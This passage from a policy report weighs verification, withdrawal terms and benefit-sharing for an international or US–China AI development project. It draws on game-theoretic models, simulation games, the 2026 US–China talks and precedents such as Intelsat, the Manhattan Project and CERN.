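A member of a joint project would have the project's latest methods, so the last column fits it better than it fits an outsider. A concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be enough for such a member to run a serious programme, and Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out sites of this size. Their figure of 10,000 for what satellites can reliably find rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

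Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They expect governments to locate the large data centres within days or weeks and think sites with 10,000 chips would also be relatively easy to find. But they agree that showing a country has no secret project would be a significant challenge.

A government could also split a training run among several harmless-looking sites, or blur the difference between training a model and running one for customers (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Satellites and site inspections help less against small, scattered sites. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect whistleblower protections and records of who has held each chip to remain useful.

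Experience with export controls shows how many chips can get past restrictions. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. American investigators have hidden location trackers in some shipments, but only those already under suspicion, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). A member government could divert chips more easily than a smuggler, because it could buy them legally and report some of them lost. To address such "missing chips", Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need a regularly renewed operating licence, which the other states could then refuse to renew.

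#### How ready the technology is

Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judged that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides trusted to check confidential information. The estimate for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a monitored agreement between the United States and China, is shorter. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the technology would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1–1%.

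Plan A's designers expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is the most reassuring published estimate, but *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

Governments also have to accept the technology. War on the Rocks notes that negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. Members of an AI project might similarly agree to count chips in known data centres but refuse searches of military sites, where a secret programme would be easiest to hide. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a purely American project fund research on verification, so that the tools exist if a government later wants an agreement.

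### Leaving openly

A treaty could also let members leave legally after giving notice. The START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed this with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered a country's supreme interests. Finke recommends a similar clause, with four months' notice, for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI.

Finke derives the four-month notice period from the case described earlier, in which an outsider suddenly obtains enough chips for a very large training run. The outsider might build a data centre in about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound by the limit while it began training and risk letting it overtake them. Four months' notice is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. Finke adds that construction times could fall, and that he would leave out the withdrawal clause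 if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

A joint project would also need notice to protect the members who stay. They would want time to change passwords, retrieve weights and replace the departing country's data centres. Finke's calculation doesn't cover how long this takes. Construction time also wouldn't limit a member that already had data centres, such as the United States. If the United States were five months from finishing AGI alone, a four-month notice period would use up most of the time its partners had to respond.

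The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI contains no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can generally leave such a treaty only if all members consent, if they intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A member could still leave unilaterally, but the legality of its departure would be doubtful. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has not returned, although the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Finke expects a country that breaks an AI agreement to suffer mainly damage to its reputation, unless its partners can physically stop its chips.

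### How much know-how to share

Countries join a project partly to learn things they could not easily learn alone. Suppose a country would need eight years to build AGI without help. If the project shares its training methods, data and research staff, the country might need only two years after leaving. This sharing makes joining more valuable to the country, but it also gives the other members more to fear if the country leaves.

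The project could instead share profits and access to finished models, but keep its methods within a small development team. Intelsat for AGI tends toward this approach by hiring companies to do the work. Most members would then learn too little to become serious competitors. But the companies it might hire have large American operations and would keep much of the know-how. The other members would be less able to break out, and the United States, which could already do so most easily, would have less to fear from them if it did.

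Members are also more likely to stay if they know what they will receive after AGI arrives. The draft treaty is interim, and its members could postpone the permanent terms until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. A member that expected to do badly in negotiating those terms would have a reason to leave beforehand, when it had already learned most of what it could from the project.

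## Whether the United States and China could share one project

A project that included both the United States and China would leave no leading power outside it to race against. But it would bring together the two governments most likely to suspect each other of planning a breakout, and the leading country would have to share its lead with its main rival.

### What each country would give up and gain

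A joint project would mainly give China technology and the United States time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up if both countries paused, while China would need about six months if the United States paused alone.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
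| Gives up | Its lead of about seven months; sole control over the pace; secrecy about its best methods | An independent frontier programme; secrecy about its chips and research |
| Gains | Longer pauses without China overtaking it; less risk of sabotage | Access to the best models; a say in how the project uses them; less reason to fear American domination |

American companies have also made plans that a joint project would disrupt. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. If a joint project took over frontier training, governments would have to decide who paid for that capacity.

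The size of the American lead affects what share of a joint project each side would accept. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 in total and a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. A race has a 30% chance of catastrophe and the winner takes everything, while a joint project has a 5% chance and the partners divide the gains. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 56 to the United States (0.8 × 0.7 × 100) and 14 to China. The joint project is worth 95 to the two countries combined.

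| American chance of winning a race | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | US shares that both would prefer to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 37–63% |
| 80% | 56 | 14 | 59–85% |
| 90% | 63 | 7 | 66–93% |

An equal partnership therefore suits the two countries when they are equally matched. With a larger lead, the United States would need to be offered more to join, but a deal would still be possible because avoiding a catastrophe creates 25 points of extra value in every row. If both governments thought a race had only a 10% chance of catastrophe, the extra value would fall to 5 points, and a slow or badly run project could easily lose that much.

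A deal based on the American lead would also be hard to keep. Once China had the project's models and methods, that lead would be gone, and China could demand a larger share or leave. The larger the initial lead, the more China would learn and the more bargaining power it would gain.

### Build first, or stop first

The United States and China could build AI together before agreeing on any limits, or they could first stop development outside the shared project. The order matters because sharing a model requires more trust than counting chips.

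#### Building together from the start

The two countries would have to share models, methods and researchers if they began by building AI together, before either had seen the other keep a promise. If the United States contributed its best model on the first day, China would gain about seven months of progress. The two countries would then resume racing from the same position if the project broke up a year later, and close races are the most dangerous in the Armstrong model.

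Both governments would have good reason to contribute their second-best model and keep their best researchers at home. They could reduce the risk by limiting the project to safety research at first, but they would then keep racing through their national programmes.

#### Stopping outside development and letting one consortium continue

Under MAGIC, members would ban advanced training outside the consortium as they set it up. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 operations. Members would require cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join.

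The consortium would start by experimenting with the largest models, which today are American. It would try to build equally capable systems whose behaviour people could understand and keep within known limits. It would slowly make these systems more capable only if it proved them safe, and otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be specialised scientific tools, for example for medical research, because members would lose little by sharing the results.

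Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that admitting every country's researchers would weaken security. They suggest broad participation in the ban and narrow participation in the most advanced research. They mention Singapore as a possible site, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

The ban does more than the consortium to end the race. The consortium gives members something in return for obeying the ban and continues research under common control. But the two governments would have to negotiate both at once, so a dispute over who ran the laboratory could delay the ban.

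#### Agreeing limits and creating a project later

Scher and colleagues would start with the limits. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that ran the agreement, and each could check the other's compliance with its own intelligence services. The rules would be strict:

- Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring.
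- Any group of more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Members would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

The agreement could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it "may include" a globally monitored development project, years of success in making AI pursue the goals people intend, and strong controls on misuse. The two countries would therefore not have to commit to the project at the start, though it could later help end the agreement.

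This order requires less trust at first. The countries would reveal where their chips were before they shared any models, and each could see whether the other kept its word. Scher and colleagues also object to starting with a joint project for a technical reason. They argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. Merging the competitors would remove the pressure to hurry but leave this problem unsolved.

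MAGIC's supporters could answer that their consortium would stop whenever it could not prove a system safe. The disagreement is partly about whether any institution could keep to that rule while running the only permitted frontier programme.

Limits on AI development need a plan for what follows them. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to expire on a fixed date could use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development. If the United States and China then returned to separate programmes on the same day, the agreement would end in another race. A joint project ready to take over could prevent this.

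#### Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, also starts with limits. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, developers would train models only in audited clusters, and research would be open to view.

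Plan A would limit and inspect separate US and Chinese projects instead of merging them. The inspections could make the restart in 2040 safer than a sudden end to all limits, but the two countries would still be competitors.

### The case for limits without a joint project

A sceptic can argue that a joint laboratory adds nothing to a reliable ban. If inspectors can show that neither country is secretly training advanced AI, the ban ends the race without a joint project. If they can't, a joint project doesn't help much, because either country could still run a secret programme.

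The Cold War offers some support for this view. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. They did this as rivals, without building missiles together. Limits alone would also spread less know-how than a joint project, so a country that quit the agreement would take less with it.

But better training methods would gradually weaken both these limits and the computing threshold in Forethought's plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, could in just over four years match what a run of 10^24 achieves today.

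This is why they would restrict research as well as chips. They think restricting research is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. A joint project could make this easier by giving many of these people legal work that both countries could observe.

Limits also offer countries less in return than a joint project would. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, countries could keep using existing AI and build specialised systems, but would give up the gains from more capable general systems for an unknown period. A joint project that advanced cautiously could provide some of those gains. A treaty that shared the profits from existing AI could too, if the United States were willing to sign it.

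Both approaches depend on detecting secret programmes in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats this as a test for Plan A, whose five-year pause would give a secret programme a long time to make progress.

### When a moratorium serves both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show when self-interest would lead both rivals to stop. This addresses a possible objection to a moratorium, that each side would gain by breaking it.

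The model has two states, a frontrunner and a follower, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to beat a rival that races, but it takes full precautions, so it causes no catastrophe if it wins.

The payoffs to each state are:

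- **Safe win:** 1.
- **Safe win by the rival:** 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0, it does as well as the winner.
- **Catastrophe:** −C for both states. C can be greater than 1, because losing control of AI may be much worse than winning is good.

Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The frontrunner therefore has a low q and the follower a high one. Let σ be the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small gain in speed has a large effect on who wins. With a 15% risk from racing, a state should pause if C is at least:

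- **If the rival pauses:** (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1
- **If the rival races:** (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 5.2q − 1 and 19.7q − 1. If the rivals are equally strong, q is 0.5 for both, so each will pause when the other does if C is above about 1.6, but will pause alone only if C is above about 8.9. The table shows the results for two levels of danger.

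| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both race or both pause | Both race or both pause |
| 80% | Both race | Both pause |
| 90% | Frontrunner pauses, follower races | Both pause |

When two outcomes are possible, the states face the trust dilemma described earlier. Roussel and colleagues call the case where only the frontrunner pauses "Subversion", because the follower exploits the frontrunner's caution.

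A longer lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the follower less willing. In the 80% row, the follower has a 20% chance of winning if both pause, but a 53% chance if it races while the frontrunner pauses. If C is 2, racing is worth the risk to the follower. The frontrunner then races too, although it would have paused if the follower had. The American lead could likewise make Washington more willing to pause but give Beijing more reason to continue.

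Sharing the benefits can change the result. If W falls from 1 to 0.5, both states pause in the 80% row even when C is only 2. A joint project could reduce W by protecting the follower against domination and giving it a share of the profits. A treaty could do the same without a joint laboratory, so the model supports sharing the benefits more clearly than it supports building AI together.

More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also favours restraint. If σ doubles to 0.2, equally strong rivals can agree to pause when C is above about 0.8, rather than 1.6. Restraint may therefore become harder once both countries see a clear path to superintelligence.

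Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. The states choose only once, they agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. In reality, a losing state might keep developing its own system. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

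They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments are taking the danger more seriously. Their examples include President Biden's executive order on AI, the 2023 declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These examples date mostly from 2023 and 2024, but the outcome in the model depends on how dangerous the two countries' current leaders think AI is. President Trump called AI "almost completely good" in November 2026.

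### What players do in simulation games

Players in a simulation game can lie, misunderstand each other and respond to politics at home, all of which Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

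Each game simulates a race to build radically transformative AI among at least four governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Players manage researchers, computing power and data, and can negotiate, spy or use force. Afterwards, an outside specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

The facilitators found that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors, which was hard to achieve and usually happened only after governments had nationalised companies or partnered with them. Deception was common even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Teams also frequently stole each other's models or methods. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time.

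This suggests that the American and Chinese governments might each need firm control over their own companies before they could share a project. American elections could also be a problem, because in the games changes of president often disrupted long-term plans, and a joint project would have to survive several such changes.

The facilitators came to see an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. They became more willing to accept China finishing first, especially with such an agreement in place. Their views, like the model, suggest that guarantees about what happens after AGI arrives are an important part of any deal, whether or not the two countries build AGI together.

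The games can reveal ways for an agreement to fail that planners have not considered, but they can't show how likely each one is. Their rules create a race, so players' racing is not evidence that governments would race. The game is also designed to make players aware of catastrophic risks, which may affect how they play. The findings rely on the judgement of three people.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that losing teams in a war game often used military force, but Katzke and Futerman may be citing the same war game, so the finding shouldn't count as independent evidence.

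### The talks of late 2026

Joint development is not on the agenda of the current US–Chinese talks. The two governments have discussed warnings, testing and military use.

In September, the United States and China agreed to a channel for serious incidents, which resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

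Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

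Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

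The leaders also differ on international rules. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. This would widen access to AI, but it is not an offer to build frontier systems with the United States.

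Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said after the summit that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its companies' lead as a defence is unlikely to share it through a joint project.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The current talks could still begin a limits-first sequence, since Scher and colleagues would also start with measures to build confidence and share information. The next step would be limits on training, which Bessent did not include among the dialogue's aims.

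## What past joint projects did to rivalry

Models and simulation games can only suggest how rivals would respond to a joint AI project. Joint projects in other fields provide evidence of what governments and companies did when they faced a real choice, but it is hard to tell whether a project caused their actions. A project can't have caused a rival programme that was already under way, although it may have sped it up or helped its supporters win funding.

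### Intelsat

#### A project founded to win a race

The United States created Intelsat partly to win the space race, not to end it. In April 1961 the Soviet Union, which had already launched the first satellite, put the first person into space. Forethought recounts that two days later President Kennedy asked how the United States could win the race, and that he accepted proposals for a global satellite network and a Moon landing. The United States led in communications satellites, so it expected a quick victory there. It also hoped to gain influence in developing countries.

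The most likely alternative to Intelsat was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which planned to use satellites in medium orbits. These needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries, but AT&T could probably have opened an international service sooner. Congress instead created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 and told it to build a global system with other countries. Intelsat chose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator and work with simpler ground stations. The joint project therefore took a slower route than AT&T wanted, while strengthening the American side against the Soviet Union.

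#### American control

The interim terms of 1964 gave each member votes according to its expected share of long-distance traffic. The United States had about 61% and the European members together about 30%. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. But if members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5%, and the United States could decide with those three countries alone.

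Intelsat's members got satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to its inventions and technical data. Their companies could win contracts only if they matched competitors on price and quality, and few could. Around 1971, the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but 92% of Intelsat's spending went there.

The founders agreed that Intelsat should be the world's single commercial satellite system. In September 1965 President Johnson told government agencies not to help other countries develop communications satellites except under Intelsat's rules. Western Europe had no rocket that could put such a satellite into geostationary orbit, so the directive let the United States enforce the agreement in a way Intelsat itself could not.

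The United States had secured a quick agreement by accepting that the terms would be renegotiated, and the permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, were much less favourable to it. Under the treaty text published by the United Nations (1981), no governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The board could act with two-thirds of the votes, or with the support of all but three governors whatever their shares, so the United States lost its veto. COMSAT also handed over the management in stages, finishing in January 1979 according to NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1979* (2023).

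#### Intersputnik

Intelsat invited the Soviet Union to join in 1964. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) notes that most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic and that the voting formula would have given the country about 0.5% of the votes. The Soviet government objected to this formula and to the goal of a single global system, which it considered hostile to its own satellites. It also objected to the requirement that members belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a condition that excluded China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam.

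In 1967 the Soviet Union proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in which each country would have one vote. It presented a draft agreement at a United Nations conference in August 1968 and invited every country to join, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia embarrassed the sponsors almost immediately. Nine communist countries signed the agreement in November 1971.

Intersputnik's members had equal votes, but the CIA expected the Soviet Union to make the important decisions because only it could build and launch the satellites. In May 1972 Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations. Intersputnik was still testing its satellite, and most of its members had not begun building a station. Its planned satellites would cover only the northern hemisphere well. The CIA concluded that Intersputnik had little chance of competing seriously and would mainly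 exchange television programmes and carry Warsaw Pact military messages. It survived, and Intersputnik (2009) listed 25 member countries.

The CIA describes Intersputnik as a counter to Intelsat, and the timing fits, since Soviet officials began hinting at a separate socialist system soon after 1964. The CIA was not a neutral observer, but the Soviet Union objected to Intelsat publicly. Intelsat affected how the Soviet Union organised and advertised its satellite system more than whether it built one. The first Soviet communications satellite flew in April 1965, the same month as Intelsat's, and the country was so large that it needed one anyway.

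The United States and the Soviet Union worked together despite their rivalry. To improve the hotline between Washington and Moscow, they agreed to send messages through both Intelsat and the Soviet satellite system, and each agreed to build a ground station for the other's satellites. The agreement let the Soviet Union use Intelsat without formally dealing with the organization.

#### Symphonie

France and West Germany, both founding members of Intelsat, posed a more serious challenge to it. In June 1967 they merged their separate national satellite projects into one, called Symphonie, and agreed to split the costs and contracts equally.

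The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) attributes the decision to the two countries' desire to catch up with American aerospace companies, win more of Intelsat's contracts, and gain prestige and bargaining power. AAAR (2014) similarly describes French policy as treating regional networks such as Symphonie as a way to counter American dominance of Intelsat.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system during the first Intelsat negotiations, but realised they lacked the technology. Symphonie made the threat more believable. Companies outside the United States received 6% of spending on the third generation of Intelsat satellites and between 28% and 37% on the fourth. The CIA saw the increase as some evidence that Symphonie had helped, although members had also been pressing Intelsat directly to place more contracts abroad.

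France also led the campaign to allow regional systems. By late 1970 Intelsat's members had accepted them in principle, provided they were technically compatible with the global system and did it no "significant economic harm". Members still disagreed about what counted as a region. France wanted to include African countries that shared its language and history, while the United States later refused to support a European system that offered more than television in North Africa and the Middle East.

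By 1970 the project's cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and its first launch had been delayed from 1969 to 1973. The partners repeatedly had to reassign work to keep the French and German shares equal. If a joint project adds a competitor to a race, that competitor may therefore be slow.

#### Whether American launch conditions led to Ariane

The European rocket Ariane ended Western Europe's dependence on American launches. In a common account of its origin, the United States would launch the Symphonie satellite only if Europe promised not to use it commercially, so Europe built its own rocket. The documents support part of this account.

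In 1968, Symphonie's directors asked NASA about a launch. NASA offered one for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellite was experimental. The directors took this as a refusal to launch any operational successor. They chose Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were already developing together.

Negotiations over later satellites made European governments more suspicious. In October 1970 an American official, U. Alexis Johnson, wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat made a negative finding. European governments understood this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to oppose the satellite to block it. In February 1971 Johnson wrote that two-thirds would have to support it. If all 77 members voted, Europe would have needed 26 votes under the first rule and 52 under the second.

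The treaty made Intelsat's findings on separate systems recommendations only, but a country with no rocket of its own would have to follow them if the United States did. COMSAT and American aerospace companies had pressed for a strict rule, under which the United States would launch only satellites that had two-thirds support in Intelsat. A NASA memorandum of August 1971, reprinted in *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, describes a softer proposal, under which the United States would also launch a satellite without that support if it had no objection itself.

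In December 1971 the European space research organisation adopted a policy of preferring European rockets if they cost at most 25% more than foreign ones. If the United States refused a launch, Europe would pay the full price of its own rocket, including development costs. The fear of refusal therefore increased what European governments were willing to spend on their own rockets.

Two former heads of the French space agency, both of whom had worked for the Ariane programme, go further. André Lebeau argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. Hubert Curien said that Symphonie "helped give 'birth'" to the decision, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*.

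Historians generally agree that American policy influenced the decision, but treat it as one cause among several:

- **Earlier plans:** European governments began negotiating over a joint rocket in 1960, before Intelsat existed. France wanted independence in space as well as in nuclear weapons.
- **Technical failure:** Europa II failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. Supporters of a European rocket needed a new design whatever the United States offered.
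- **A political bargain:** The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes how governments traded projects in 1973. France got its rocket, West Germany a leading part in the Spacelab laboratory for the Space Shuttle, and Britain a maritime satellite.

The order of events also weakens the common account. Europe approved Ariane in July 1973, but France and West Germany did not sign the final Symphonie launch contract until June 1974. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, that contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. It was signed too late to have influenced the approval of Ariane, which the 1968 reply and the 1970–72 dispute could have caused.

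The United States also used its launch policy to limit the spread of missiles, because a rocket that launches satellites can be adapted to carry nuclear weapons. It had refused to help France with missiles since 1964, so France might have found American rockets hard to buy on acceptable terms even without Intelsat.

The case is still a warning for a project that would use control of an essential supply to keep competitors out. Britain had argued that Europe should buy American launches because they were cheaper, but every condition the Americans imposed weakened that argument and strengthened the French one.

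#### What became of the monopoly

In Via Satellite (2026), the engineer who proposed a company to sell the Ariane rocket recalls that an Intelsat order in 1977 made his plan more credible. Ariane first carried an Intelsat satellite in 1983, and by the 1990s it made most of the world's commercial launches.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then lost ground to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. The United States eventually licensed private competitors too, although a ruling reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, describes limits on their services to protect American treaty obligations. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001 and left a small organisation, ITSO, to check that it still served every country without discrimination. ITSO (2026) says Intelsat has not given it enough money to do the job properly.

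### The wartime atomic project

Britain and the United States first worked on the atomic bomb separately. Britain was ahead in 1941 and showed little interest in a full merger. By early 1943 the United States had overtaken it and stopped sharing much of its research. Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation that August with the Quebec Agreement. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to outsiders without the other's consent. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and Canada took part too.

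The governments behind the Manhattan Project were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, but they did not slow down when that race ended. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

#### The Soviet bomb

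The partners tried to keep the project secret from the Soviet Union, their ally. They failed, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. Stalin had begun a small programme during the war and expanded it greatly within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design.

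The American success clearly sped up the Soviet programme, but it is much less clear that excluding the Soviet Union did. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt and Churchill had told him about theirs. Better treatment might have made him less suspicious, but the bomb would still have had military value.

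#### Cutting off Britain

Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in September 1944 to continue cooperating after the war. Congress did not know about this promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which made it a crime to share most atomic information with any foreign country. Britain had contributed scientists to a successful joint project but could no longer see the results.

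A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, five months after the McMahon Act became law, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The timing doesn't show that the Act caused the decision, because Britain had already begun to prepare. In December 1945 ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium, and the air force formally asked for a bomb in August 1946.

Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, attributes Britain's decision to build a bomb mainly to a feeling that a great power had to own such an important weapon. The end of American cooperation made the programme more expensive, because British scientists had to rediscover what their American colleagues already knew. It also strengthened the case for independence among ministers who resented how the United States treated them. But Britain might well have built its own bomb even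 if the partnership had continued.

British governments then hoped that a hydrogen bomb would persuade the United States to share information again, and they hurried to test one before an international ban could stop them. The two countries resumed close cooperation only in 1958, when Congress changed the law after British hydrogen bomb tests and the shock of the first Soviet satellite.

The hurry may have made the work less safe. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale that made bomb material caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the nearby countryside. The immediate cause was a badly controlled heating procedure. Historians also point to the heavy demand for hydrogen bomb material, which led engineers to push the reactor beyond its original purpose.

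### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would put atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, under an international authority. Other countries would accept inspections first, and the United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls came into force. A country that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

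The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then agree on controls. This would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not making one. The American plan would have let the United States keep its monopoly until late in the process, and the United States would still have known how to build a bomb if the process broke down. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect.

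Historians disagree about how much the plan's wording mattered. Some blame Bernard Baruch, who presented it, for adding the clause on punishment and the veto to a more flexible draft by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted foreign inspectors and foreign ownership of Soviet mines on any terms. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder. The Soviet bomb programme had by then been a top priority for almost a year, so the plan's failure didn't start it.

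The plan never operated, so it provides evidence about how hard it is to agree on a global sole-developer project, but not about how rivals behave after joining one.

### CERN and Dubna

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, partly to stop their physicists from leaving for the United States. Chatham House notes that CERN, unlike Intelsat, gave each member one vote. It could not stop members from running their own laboratories, and neither superpower was a member.

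In 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other communist countries, including China, set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. Histories usually describe it as an eastern counterpart to CERN. The Soviet Union already had two laboratories there, one of which had started a large particle accelerator in 1949. CERN may have influenced the decision to make Dubna international, but Soviet research in particle physics had begun before it.

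The laboratories competed to build the most powerful particle accelerator. Dubna took the record in 1957, CERN in 1959 and the American laboratory at Brookhaven in 1960. Each could still use the others' published results, and scientists soon began to visit each other's laboratories. In 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment for a new Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov in return for access to it.

Particle physics laboratories competed on friendly terms, but they had little reason to be more hostile, since CERN did no military research and had nothing to sell. Their example is therefore weak evidence about an international AI project, whose results would be worth a great deal of money and power.

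### The International Space Station

The United States planned a space station with Europe, Canada and Japan in the 1980s, while the Soviet Union ran its own. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the two programmes merged, and Russia formally became a partner in the 1990s. The American government wanted Russian experience and lower costs. It also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed so that they would not sell their skills to countries developing missiles.

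Joining the International Space Station gave Russia less reason to build its own, and the partnership continued through the wars in Ukraine. But better relations after the Cold War had made the partnership possible, so it would be wrong to credit the station with ending the rivalry between the American and Russian space programmes.

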